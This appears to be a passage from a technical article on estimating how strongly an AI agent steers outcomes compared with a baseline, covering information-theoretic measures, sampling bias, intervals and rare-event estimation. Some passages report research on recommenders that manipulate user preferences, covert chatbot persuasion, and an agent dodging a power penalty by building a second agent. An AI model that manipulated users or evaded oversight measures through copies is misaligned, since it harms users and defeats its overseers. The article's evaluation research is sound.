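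Paired runs can also drift back together. A page by the German climate computing centre, DKRZ, describes regional climate simulations that diverge after a small change and later converge again. It also shows that a distribution can stay predictable when single runs don't, using the example of Hamburg, where nobody can forecast the weather far ahead but next June will be warmer than January.

The rate of differences within pairs needs a baseline. With the package in the same place, the sighted agent and the random chooser go to different shelves in 7 pairs out of 8, but so do two random choosers with different random numbers. To detect the sighted agent's steering from the shelves it visits, the evaluator has to hold the package's location fixed, let everything else vary, and compare the agent's distribution over shelves with the random chooser's. Averaged over locations, the KL divergence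 is 2.11 bits.

Holding more of the starting state fixed can only raise this average. If the evaluator also fixes every random number, each policy has only one possible outcome, and the divergence is infinite whenever the two outcomes differ, so it makes sense to fix only what the agent could know and respond to. Lozano-Durán and Arranz (2022), in *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems*, divide the possible states of a chaotic system into a finite number of cells and note that even a little noise makes the future uncertain over long periods, so an agent's knowledge of the starting state eventually stops being useful.

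When an evaluator compares paired runs in a simulator that is itself an AI model, an agent's effects may look more predictable than they are. Selz and Craig (2026) found that none of the AI weather models they tested reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, small differences showed no sign of the accelerated growth that makes real weather unpredictable.

### Where the agent ends

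The evaluator also has to decide what belongs to the agent and what belongs to its environment. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of agency depends on where the evaluator draws this boundary. They recall Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, they argue that the boundary in a learning system could be drawn around a whole neural network or only its last few layers.

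The question of which outcomes to measure comes up often with language-model agents. *GroundEval* (2026) notes that agents increasingly work with long-running memory and private workspaces. *Planarian* (2026), which is about undoing agents' mistakes, distinguishes an agent's context from the state of its local machine and the state of remote services, and says all three must be kept consistent.

The border between agent and environment affects what the baseline policy can use. Suppose the sighted agent made notes yesterday about where today's packages are. If the notes count as part of the agent, the random chooser replaces both, and the score on success is 2.11 bits, which measures the agent and its notes together. If the notes count as part of the environment, an older model can serve as the baseline and read them. The score then measures only what the agent adds to the notes, and it would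 be zero if the older model also fetched the package 7 times in 8.

The border also determines which effects count. An agent's notes can add several bits to the score even if nobody reads them again and they have no consequences, but they may matter a great deal if a copy of the agent reads them tomorrow. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* favors ranking only states of the environment, so that an agent can't score well just by changing its own internal state. But if the evaluator ignores everything that belongs to the agent, copies can become a loophole. Naiff and Goel describe how an agent could avoid a penalty on gaining power by building a second agent, because the penalty covers only what the first agent can do. A reasonable rule is to exclude only what disappears when the run ends, and to count surviving notes and copies as outcomes.

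Some variables differ merely because the agent is switched on. Armstrong and Levinstein would leave out the AI's own electricity consumption for this reason, but they would allow the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to notice.

### Outcomes inside people

Some of the effects evaluators most want to measure are on beliefs and preferences, which they can't observe directly. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) infer preferences from people's choices. They assume a formula for how preferences lead to choices, then train a model on past choices to predict how preferences would develop under a new recommender. The baseline is a recommender that shows items at random.

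Carroll and colleagues measure a shift in a user's preferences as the difference between two quantities: how well the items the user chose match the user's current preferences, and how well those items would have matched the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew.

| Recommender | Match with current preferences | Match with baseline preferences | Gap |
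|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Trained for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The second recommender gets the most engagement, but it also changes its users the most. When Carroll and colleagues used the trained model instead of the true preferences, the gap was 3.53 for the second recommender and 1.54 for the third. The second recommender's gap was still larger, but by a little more than twofold instead of twelvefold. They acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that long-term training would lead to manipulation, and that real preferences are more complex.

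Persuasion researchers usually ask people for their views instead. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some, the chatbot argued against their position on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, whereas one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. If attitudes follow a bell curve whose width stays the same, the KL divergences are about 0.0008 and 0.09 bits, so a shift about ten times as large gives a divergence more than a hundred times as large. One reason for the weak effect is that basic income never came up for 40% of the stealth group.

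The experiment also shows that a coarse variable can hide an effect. The stealth effect was just large enough to detect on an index of three questions. When Velez and colleagues reduced one of the questions to a yes-or-no vote, the estimated effect was one percentage point, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7, which includes zero.

The size of an effect can also depend on when it is measured. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues required people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. The shift in attitudes was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later. Repeated exposure doesn't necessarily increase the effect either, as Velez and colleagues' weekly surveys showed no clear sign of growth during the eight weeks.

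An evaluator who measures an outcome later has to measure the baseline later as well. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), an index of persuasion rose from 0.087 straight after the conversation to 0.158 two weeks later, but the index for a neutral chatbot also rose, from −0.020 to 0.030. The difference between the two chatbots therefore grew only from 0.107 to 0.128, and in a sample of about 50 people that increase could easily be chance.

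Many studies can't show whether effects last. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), for instance, measured beliefs only immediately after a conversation. *Talk2AI* (2026) criticises treating attitude change as a single end-point, and provides data on people who discussed the same topic with a chatbot over four weeks.

What people say in a questionnaire may also differ from what they go on to do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, therefore measured both attitudes and donations of real money to a charity. They found AI more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

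### Choosing the variables

The simplest way to choose outcome variables is to ask the people whom the system will affect. A warehouse owner would name deliveries and thefts but not pillars. However, the evaluator will miss any important effect that these people don't foresee or mention. Armstrong and Levinstein try to reduce that risk by naming a vast number of unrelated variables, in the hope that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. Their method could miss a serious but local harm, such as the theft of one package.

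A second option is to learn the variables from data, as Carroll and colleagues do with preferences. The same idea works for text, using learned numerical summaries. Learning the variables avoids having to name each one, but assumes that whatever best predicts the data is also what matters. Carroll and colleagues learn the preferences that best predict people's next choices, and they concede that such momentary preferences may not capture what people want in the long run.

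The third option, which Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty uses, is to search many variables for the largest differences. They let the AI estimate the largest difference, but an evaluator who estimates it from test runs will overestimate it. Suppose two identical agents each do 100 runs, and the evaluator records 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no variables, each of which is true half the time. The largest observed difference between the agents will typically be about 24 percentage points, although every true difference is zero.

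One remedy is to search in half of the runs and measure the chosen variable in the other half, where the difference will usually shrink to a few points. Another is to make the test for each variable stricter. The p-value of a difference is the chance of one at least as large if the policies had the same effect. With 1,000 variables and no real effects, about 50 will have p-values below 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts all m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

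k-th smallest p-value ≤ 0.05 · k / m

It then accepts that difference and all those with smaller p-values. If the tests are independent, on average at most 5% of the accepted differences will be false.

Hackenburg and colleagues used this method to test whether AI's advantage over human persuaders depended on any of 14 characteristics of the listener. They found evidence for two, the listener's initial attitude and prior knowledge of the issue. They also compared AI with 318 estimates for individual human persuaders. Three of these estimates were higher than AI's with p-values below 0.05, but chance alone would produce about 16, so the three are not evidence that any individual was more persuasive than AI.

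These corrections guard against chance differences but not trivial ones. For example, the software's name in the robot's log differs in every run, so it will pass any statistical test. MacDermott and colleagues face the same problem when they search over goals, and suggest either leaving the system's own actions out of the target variables or penalising complicated goals. A search also assumes that the list includes the variables that matter, and someone still has to judge which of the differences it finds are important.

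## How far can a limited number of runs mislead?

Chance can look like steering even if the evaluator records only one outcome variable. Suppose an evaluator watches the random chooser for 100 runs and notes the package's shelf and the chosen shelf each time. The true mutual information between the two is zero, but the plug-in estimate averages about 0.4 bits, because the runs fall unevenly into the 64 cells of the table and this unevenness is counted as dependence between the shelves.

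### Why chance looks like information

The error starts with the entropy estimate, which is too low on average when there are few runs. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If somebody tosses it twice, the plug-in estimate is zero when both tosses give the same side and 1 bit when they differ. Each happens half the time, so the estimate averages half a bit. *A toolbox for the fast information analysis* (Magri, Whittingstall and colleagues, 2009) explains the same effect in brain recordings. With few trials, one sees less of the range of possible responses, so they seem less variable than they are.

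The size of the error follows from an argument in Paninski's *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (2003). Write p̂ for the observed frequencies of m possible outcomes in N runs. The plug-in estimate is −Σ p̂ ln p̂. An evaluator who knew the true probabilities could use −Σ p̂ ln p instead, which is right on average. The second quantity exceeds the first by exactly KL(p̂ ‖ p), which is never negative, so the plug-in estimate is too low by the average of that divergence. When the frequencies are close to the true probabilities,

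KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≈ ½ Σ (p̂ − p)² / p

The average of (p̂ − p)² is p(1 − p)/N, so the whole sum averages (m − 1)/(2N) nats.

Mutual information equals H(X) + H(A) − H(X, A), where the last term is the entropy of the pair. In a table with r rows and s columns, the first two entropies are too low by (r − 1)/(2N) and (s − 1)/(2N), and the entropy of the pair is too low by (rs − 1)/(2N). The last error is the largest, and it enters with a minus sign. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, combines the three in this way. In bits, the result is

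bias ≈ (r − 1)(s − 1) / (2N ln 2)

For eight shelves and 100 runs, the formula gives 49/(200 ln 2) = 0.35 bits, but this is only the leading term. The exact average for the random chooser is higher, at 0.42 bits, because there are fewer than two runs per cell. With 1,000 runs, the exact average falls to 0.04 bits.

Errors from a small sample can be larger than the quantity being measured. In Bâ's example, a table of three age groups and four levels of insurance claim, the true mutual information is 0.014 bits. An estimate from 100 drivers has a bias about three times that size.

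The bias can also be zero. A blind agent that always goes to shelf 1 fills a single column, so its plug-in estimate is exactly zero, the true value. Paninski points out that the bias can be negative if few cells ever fill. An agent that always finds the package uses only eight of the 64 cells, so its estimate after 100 runs is about 0.05 bits too low on average.

Comparing two sets of runs by KL divergence has a similar problem. If the same policy produces both sets, with 100 runs each and eight equally likely outcomes, the plug-in estimate of the divergence averages about 0.10 bits rather than zero. The estimate is infinite if the agent reaches any outcome that never occurred in the baseline runs. An outcome that the baseline policy reaches on average once in 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of never occurring in 1,000 baseline runs, and the estimate is then infinite if the agent reaches that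 outcome.

A common fix, which goes back to Laplace, is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the baseline's record. After 1,000 failures and no successes, the baseline's estimated success rate is 1/1,002, and a perfect agent scores 9.97 bits. After 2,000 failures, the same agent scores 10.97 bits. The score is finite, but it depends on how many times the evaluator ran the baseline.

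### What a failing baseline can prove

It is more honest to ask how high the baseline's success rate q could be. If q is the true rate, the chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound

q ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 1,000 baseline runs all fail, the upper bound on the baseline's success probability is 0.003, so even an agent known to succeed every time has shown only log₂(1/0.003) ≈ 8.4 bits of steering. The same limit applies to its bits of optimisation because they depend on the same probability. Each further bit doubles the number of baseline runs needed, so showing 20 bits would take about 3.1 million runs.

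The agent's own record adds some uncertainty. Suppose it has succeeded in all of 100 runs. To be 95% sure of both rates at once, the evaluator can allow a 2.5% risk of error for each. The agent's success rate is then at least 96.4% and the baseline's at most 0.37%, which proves a KL divergence of 7.6 bits. (*Scoring What Matters* (2026) gives the same formula for the upper limit, with 0.025 in place of 0.05, because it uses a two-sided interval.)

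If no baseline run succeeds, the runs set no upper limit on the steering. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the lower bound on a rare event's probability stays at zero until somebody observes the event. A baseline that truly never succeeds would make the divergence infinite. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that ordinary sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. For a perfect agent, those two baseline probabilities would give 33 and 66 bits of steering.

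Sometimes the evaluator can calculate the baseline's chance of success instead of estimating it from runs. For example, a typist that picks each character at random from 27 keys has a 27⁻¹⁰ chance of producing a particular ten-character command. This works only if the evaluator can list every sequence of actions that succeeds.

### Correcting the bias

The oldest remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, adds (m − 1)/(2N) nats back to each entropy. The evaluator has to decide whether m is the number of possible outcomes or the number observed so far, and the choice matters when many outcomes are possible but rare. The table gives the average estimate of mutual information from 100 runs, in bits, for three agents and three ways of correcting it. The last column shows the estimate minus the average score after shuffling, a method explained below.

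| Agent | True value | Plug-in | Miller–Madow, all 64 cells | Miller–Madow, observed cells | Shuffled average subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random chooser | 0 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Sighted, errors spread evenly | 2.11 | 2.35 | 2.00 | 2.32 | 1.93 |
| Perfect | 3 | 2.95 | 2.60 | 3.00 | 2.52 |

None of the corrections is best for all three agents. Counting observed cells works perfectly for the perfect agent but removes little of the bias in the sighted agent's estimate, because most of that agent's possible errors haven't happened yet. Counting all 64 cells works better for the random chooser and the sighted agent, but makes the perfect agent look worse than it is.

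The formula assumes that every possible cell has received several runs, so it barely helps when outcomes greatly outnumber runs. If 500 outcomes are equally likely, the true entropy is 9 bits, but ten runs can't produce an uncorrected estimate above log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits. Paninski shows that in such cases the Miller–Madow correction recovers only about 0.7 bits. The jackknife, which estimates the bias by leaving out one run at a time, recovers about 1.4.

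A later method, Paninski's own estimator, gives each outcome a weight that depends on how often it occurred, chosen to keep the worst possible error small. In a test with 200 categories and 50 samples, its largest error was about half the jackknife's and a fifth of the plug-in estimate's. *Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* (2019) uses a Bayesian method that relies mostly on states observed at least twice. This method assumes that some states repeat and that its prior for the distribution is reasonable.

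*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), a study of small neural networks, applied Miller–Madow and three later corrections to the same tables. With plenty of data, all four made little difference. With sparse data, Miller–Madow subtracted 3.7 bits on average and gave values as low as −3.2, which is impossible for mutual information. The other three also failed, but without producing such obvious errors. Evaluators should therefore calculate the Miller–Madow correction even if they prefer another method. If the correction is a large part of the estimate, they need more runs or fewer categories.

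Using fewer categories is often the best option, because the true score for a coarse variable is a lower bound on the true score for a finer one. Paninski's general strategy is to start with a few categories and divide them further as data accumulate, fixing the categories without looking at the results.

### Shuffling the labels

An evaluator can also shuffle the recorded choices among the runs, as for a blurred policy, to measure the score of a policy that has no information. Magri and colleagues use this shuffle to test whether an estimate is further from zero than chance would explain. Repeating it 999 times shows how the plug-in estimate behaves when the true value is zero. If k of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the original, the p-value is (k + 1)/1,000.

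A formula can replace the shuffling when data are plentiful. Bâ uses the standard result that, when there is no real connection, 2N times the plug-in estimate in nats follows a chi-square distribution with (r − 1)(s − 1) degrees of freedom. For the shelves and 100 runs, this puts the 5% threshold at 0.48 bits. But the formula gives an average estimate of 0.35 bits, while the true average is 0.42, so the random chooser would exceed the threshold far more often than one time in 20. Shuffling avoids this error because the shuffled tables are as sparse as the original.

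To compare an agent with a separate baseline, the evaluator shuffles the labels "agent" and "baseline" among the runs. Suppose the agent succeeds in seven of eight runs, and a baseline that chooses at random succeeds in one of eight. Of the 12,870 ways to assign the labels, only 65 give the agent at least seven successes, so the p-value is 0.005. Sixteen runs can therefore be enough to show that the agent outperforms the baseline, but they give only a rough estimate of the difference, since the exact 95% intervals for the success rates are 47% to 99.7% for the agent and 0.3% to 53% for the baseline.

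Shuffling assumes that the runs are interchangeable. Suppose the evaluator uses ten warehouses, each of which keeps its packages at one end, and a blind agent learns which end but never sees a package. Shuffling across all warehouses would show a strong connection between the packages' locations and the agent's choices, because the agent knows which end each warehouse uses. Shuffling only within each warehouse would show no connection, because this tests only whether the agent knows where the package is in a given run.

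Some researchers also subtract the average shuffled score from the estimate. This correction is exactly right for a blind agent but subtracts too much for a sighted one, whose choices avoid most of the cells that shuffling fills. It lowers the sighted agent's average to 1.93 bits, below the true 2.11. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, a neuroscience study that used 100 shuffles, also found that the corrected estimate was most accurate when there was little information and slightly too low when there was a lot.

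Another correction, quadratic extrapolation, recalculates the score from halves and quarters of the data, fits a curve to the results and extends it to an unlimited number of runs. According to *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, the corrected scores still mostly err upward with extrapolation and downward with shuffling, so the two together roughly bracket the true value. Both corrections work well once there are about four runs per cell, which means 256 runs for the eight shelves.

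### Intervals and continuous outcomes

Bootstrap intervals are popular because they need no formula for the uncertainty. The evaluator draws N runs with replacement from the N recorded ones, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recalculated scores form the interval. The method assumes that the recorded runs represent everything that could have happened. If all 1,000 baseline runs failed, every resample contains only failures, and *Scoring What Matters* notes that the interval collapses to [0, 0].

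The bootstrap doesn't remove bias either. A resample repeats some runs and omits others, so its table is even more uneven than the original. For the random chooser, a bootstrap interval for mutual information will almost always exclude the true value of zero. Paninski warns more generally that standard intervals greatly understate the error when data are sparse, because the estimates can be close to one another but all far from the true value.

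For success rates there are better options. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small evaluations of language models with known success rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval, which assumes a bell curve, contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also fell short. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval,

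[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed success rate in n runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It never collapses to a point, even if every run succeeds or fails.

All these intervals assume independent runs. If an evaluator runs each of ten tasks ten times, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 runs are worth only 100/(1 + 9 · 0.5) ≈ 18 independent ones.

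Continuous outcomes, such as where a robot stops, have no natural cells. Nearest-neighbour estimators use the distance from each run's outcome to the closest other outcomes: short distances mean that outcomes are dense there, and therefore probable. Witter (2021), in *A note on the unbiased estimation of mutual information*, notes that for one such method, the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator, it is possible to calculate the bias explicitly. The evaluator has to supply a meaningful distance, and the probability density must be nearly constant between neighbours. A robot that often stops at exactly the same point violates this, because the distance is then zero and its logarithm infinite. (Neural-network estimators can handle text, but have limits of their own.)

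### Reaching rare successes

None of these corrections helps if the baseline never succeeds. The evaluator can then make success more common and correct for having done so. Suppose a robot must take the correct turn at each of 20 junctions. A random chooser succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about once in a million runs. Importance sampling runs a different policy r, and weights each success by how much less likely the baseline q was to act that way:

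q(success) = average under r of [q(run) / r(run)] · (1 if the run succeeds, 0 if not)

If r takes the correct turn 90% of the time, it succeeds in about 12% of runs. Each success has a weight of (0.5/0.9)²⁰ ≈ 7.8 × 10⁻⁶, and multiplying the two gives 2⁻²⁰. With 1,000 runs, the typical error is about 9%, or 0.12 bits. Ordinary sampling would need around 145 million runs to be as accurate.

The method can miss routes to success that r hardly ever takes. Suppose a robot that takes the wrong turn at all 20 junctions also reaches the goal. This doubles the baseline's true chance of success. But r takes this route only once in 10²⁰ runs, so the evaluator will almost certainly never see it, and the estimate stays at 2⁻²⁰ with the same small apparent error. This overstates a perfect agent's steering by one bit. Overlooking a route always makes the baseline seem weaker than it is, and so makes the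 agent's steering seem greater.

For language models, finding a good r is the hard part. Wu and Hilton searched for inputs that made small models produce a rare word, and warned that the method will probably fail if the search finds no examples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead adjusted a model's weights until it produced the rare output more often. In the setting that was easiest to verify, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, with training included. With GPT-2, a small model, and 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or about four bits of steering.

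Splitting keeps the baseline policy but spends more runs on promising attempts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes the idea as writing one tiny probability as a product of larger ones:

q(success) = q(stage 1) · q(stage 2 | stage 1) · … · q(success | last stage)

In the junction example, an evaluator could start 1,000 random choosers and stop them after five junctions. About 31 will have made no mistake. The evaluator copies these until there are 1,000 again, runs them through the next five junctions, and repeats the process for four stages in total. Each stage has a success rate of about 1/32, and multiplying the four rates gives about one in a million. The typical error in this estimate is half a bit. With 4,000 ordinary runs, the evaluator would have only a 0.4% chance of seeing even one success.

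Splitting requires an environment that the evaluator can save and copy, and a signal of progress. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested a version on a small model that wrote a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. They proved that the estimate is right on average with any signal. But when they grouped unfinished stories at random, 91% of estimates were zero, balanced by a few that were far too high. Grouping stories first by the model's internal activity and later by a toxicity score reduced the share of zeros to 3% and made the method about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Using the toxicity score throughout made it less efficient than ordinary sampling, probably because the openings of stories reveal little about how they end.

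### A small evaluation, step by step

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how much the sighted agent steers whether the package arrives, and can do at most 900 runs in addition to a short pilot.

1. Before any runs, the evaluator writes down the outcome variable (whether the package is at the loading door after ten minutes), the baseline policy (the random chooser), the measure and the number of runs. Stopping as soon as a difference appears would make false alarms more common.

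2. The evaluator draws the package's shelf at random for every run, independently of which policy will act. This keeps the runs independent and ensures that no blind policy can succeed more than one time in eight.

3. The pilot gives rough success rates, which determine how to divide 800 of the runs. The error in the logarithm of the lift is smallest when each policy's share is proportional to √((1 − rate)/rate). For rates of 7/8 and 1/8, the baseline should get seven times as many runs as the agent, so the agent gets 100 and the random chooser 700. For small effects, the evaluator needs more runs. Detecting a rise from 12.5% to 20% four times out of five takes about 375 runs for each policy.

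4. As a null comparison, the evaluator uses the last 100 runs for the random chooser in place of the agent, with the same software and records. The score should be close to zero. If it isn't, something in the set-up treats the two groups differently.

5. The evaluator calculates the scores, their intervals and a p-value from shuffled labels.

Suppose the agent delivers 88 packages in 100 runs and the random chooser delivers 91 in 700 runs. The 97.5% Wilson intervals (z = 2.24) for their delivery rates are 79% to 94% for the agent and 10% to 16% for the random chooser. Combining the extremes of these two intervals gives intervals for comparisons between the rates, with at least roughly 95% confidence.

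| Measure | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in success rate | 75 points | 63 to 83 points |
| Lift | 6.8 | 4.9 to 9.0 |
| KL divergence on success | 2.08 bits | 1.4 to 2.7 bits |

With 9,999 shuffles, the p-value would be 0.0001, the lowest value possible with that many. The plug-in estimate of the KL divergence is biased by only about 0.01 bits, because there are two outcomes.

A hundred runs are too few to estimate the agent's information about the shelf from the 64-cell table. But because the evaluator made all shelves equally likely, an inequality that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved shows that the information is at least the KL divergence between the agent's success rate and 1/8. The lower end of the agent's ordinary 95% interval is 80%, which gives at least 1.7 bits.

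If all 700 baseline runs had failed, the evaluator should report a KL divergence of "at least 5.2 bits" rather than a single estimate. To prove a higher figure, the evaluator would need more baseline runs, an exact calculation or one of the rare-event methods, along with an account of which routes to success the method could have missed.

Evaluators should publish the number of runs and successes for each policy, the result of the null comparison, and every other outcome variable they examined. Readers can then calculate a different measure or interval from the same counts and correct for the number of variables examined.

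## Can steering be estimated when the outcomes are text, files or web pages?

Language-model agents produce emails, code and web pages, which rarely repeat exactly. Suppose the agent in the shelf example writes a report after each run, and the evaluator collects 100 reports, all different. Each report appears with only one shelf in the table of counts, so it identifies the shelf. The plug-in estimate of the mutual information between shelf and report is then about 2.95 bits, close to the maximum of 3, even if the agent is blind and its reports never mention a shelf. The plug-in estimate of the KL divergence from a baseline is infinite, because the two policies never write the same report. This is an extreme case of plug-in bias, and more runs may not reduce it, for example if every report includes the exact time and so never repeats.

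Counting also treats two descriptions of the same state as two states. Song and colleagues used a language model to reword the descriptions of positions in two simple games, a grid and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. After the rewording, counting gave estimates of effective empowerment that were typically off by 0.30 bits in the grid and 0.44 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. A neural estimator that compares the meanings of the texts was off by 0.05 and 0.13 bits.

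### Scoring outcomes with a network

Neural estimators replace the table of counts with a function that gives every outcome a score, including outcomes it has never seen. Many of them start from a formula by Donsker and Varadhan. In bits, for any scoring function f,

KL(p ‖ q) ≥ (average of f under p) − log₂ (average of 2^f under q)

Suppose f gives a score of 1 if the package arrives and 0 if it doesn't. For the sighted agent and the random chooser, the right side is then 0.875 − log₂ 1.125 = 0.71 bits, a valid lower bound but well below the true value of 2.11. The best possible score is the log-ratio log₂ [p(y)/q(y)], which is 2.81 for success and −2.81 for failure and gives exactly 2.11 bits. Any other score falls short by KL(p ‖ r), where r is the distribution q(y) · 2^f(y), rescaled to add up to one. A KL divergence is never negative, so no score can give more than 2.11 bits if the averages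 are exact.

*MINE* (2018) trains a neural network to find a good f for estimating mutual information, with real pairs of X and Y as p and mismatched pairs as q. The same method works for the KL divergence between any two distributions, as *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) explains, so an evaluator can use it to compare a system's runs with a baseline's.

The averages are never exact, though, and rare outcomes can dominate the second one. Suppose an agent always succeeds and the baseline succeeds once in a million runs, so the true divergence is 19.9 bits. A sample of 1,000 baseline runs will almost certainly include no successes. The network can then raise the estimate without limit by giving success an ever higher score, because nothing in the second average offsets it. If one baseline run succeeds, the second average grows too, and the estimate can't exceed log₂ 1,000,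 or about 10 bits. A method called SMILE restricts the scores to a fixed range to make the estimates less erratic.

### Picking out the true partner

InfoNCE, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced, is steadier. The network receives one shelf number and K reports, only one of which comes from the same run, and gives each report a probability of being the right one. The estimate is

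log₂ K − average of log₂ [1 / (probability given to the true report)]

Suppose every report names the correct shelf. Among 512 reports, about 64 name the same shelf, so the network can at best give each of these a probability of 1/64. The estimate is 9 − 6 = 3 bits, which is right.

The second term can't be negative, so the estimate can't exceed log₂ K, or 9 bits for K = 512. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) gives a short proof of this limit. If an agent copies a random 20-letter code from one web page to another, the two pages share 94 bits, and InfoNCE would need about 2 × 10²⁸ reports at a time for its estimate to get that high.

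*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) compares InfoNCE with NWJ, a close relative of MINE. When mutual information is high and batches are small, InfoNCE's estimates vary little but are too low, while NWJ's are right on average but vary widely.

Ryu, Yeddanapudi and Xu (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, argue that InfoNCE isn't a valid estimator of mutual information. One difficulty is that adding the same amount to the scores of all the reports for a given shelf doesn't change the network's choice, so training doesn't determine that amount. Ryu and colleagues add an "anchor" class to the choice, which greatly reduces the bias. The problem matters for effective empowerment because Song and colleagues estimate it by subtracting one InfoNCE score from another. They note that the undetermined amounts may not cancel, and some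 of their estimates are negative, although the true quantity can't be.

### A limit on every guaranteed estimate

A better network can't remove the ceiling if the evaluator also wants a guarantee. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) consider any method whose lower bound on KL(p ‖ q) is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distributions are. They prove that, with N samples from q, the reported bound will be no higher than log N at least 96% of the time, even if the evaluator knows p exactly. With 1,000 baseline runs, the limit is about 10 bits.

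Suppose we alter the baseline so that each run has a 1-in-N chance of using the tested system instead. The altered baseline reaches every outcome at least 1/N times as often as the system does, so the divergence between them is at most log N. But there is at least a one-in-four chance that N runs of the altered baseline include no replacements, in which case they look just like runs of the original. A method that uses N baseline runs and has to be right about the altered baseline therefore can't often report more than log N for the original.

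*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the theorem for N samples from each distribution, which is what an evaluator usually has.

McAllester and Stratos prove that N runs can establish at most 2 ln N + 5 nats of mutual information, or about 27 bits for 1,000 runs. The limit exists because it is hard to prove that a text is unpredictable. If an evaluator collects 1,000 reports and all are different, the agent might still be drawing them from a list of only ten million, since 1,000 draws from such a list have just a 5% chance of including a repeat. A choice from that list carries at most 23 bits.

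The theorems leave several things open:

- An evaluator can still prove smaller amounts, such as the 8.4 bits that 1,000 failed baseline runs can show for a perfect agent.
- The limit doesn't apply if the evaluator knows enough about the distributions, as with a random typist.
- Estimates without a guarantee can be much higher and still be accurate.

McAllester and Stratos estimate mutual information by training one model to predict a text alone and another to predict it from a related text, then subtracting the second model's average loss from the first's. On artificial data with 153 bits of mutual information, this gave 150 bits, while MINE gave 50 and InfoNCE reached its maximum of 7. They tuned every method using the true value, so all of them might do worse in practice. The estimate was 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits for randomly paired articles, close to the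 true value of zero.

The estimate can be too high or too low because each model's surprise is only an upper limit on the true entropy. McAllester and Stratos point out that we can never rule out a far better model that would predict the text more accurately. For instance, a string of digits that looks random may come from a short program.

### How the estimators compare

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) found no method that was best in every case. Nearest-neighbour methods beat MINE and InfoNCE on simple data with few dimensions, and needed much less computation. Methods based on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, worked best when the mutual information was large, but their accuracy depended on the form of the data. When the true value was 128 nats, one such method estimated about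 100 on bell-shaped data, but only 50 after a transformation that left the mutual information unchanged.

Most of these methods need continuous numerical data. *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion* (Foresti, Franzese and Michiardi, 2026) introduces INFO-SEDD, which works directly on text. It uses a model that learns to restore masked symbols in sequences. The table gives average estimates, in nats, for artificial sequences.

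| True value | INFO-SEDD | Diffusion for continuous data | SMILE | MINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 14.0 | 12.8 | 10.2 |
| 30 | 29.8 | 31.1 | 21.8 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 47.8 | 32.6 | 19.0 | 7.2 |

The true mutual information between real texts is unknown, so the estimators were tested for consistency instead. Each summary was paired with its own article with probability ρ and with a random article otherwise. The mutual information should then rise almost in a straight line as ρ goes from 0 to 1. INFO-SEDD's estimates came closest to this. Some other methods' estimates also rose steadily, but to values far below what the length of the summaries would suggest.

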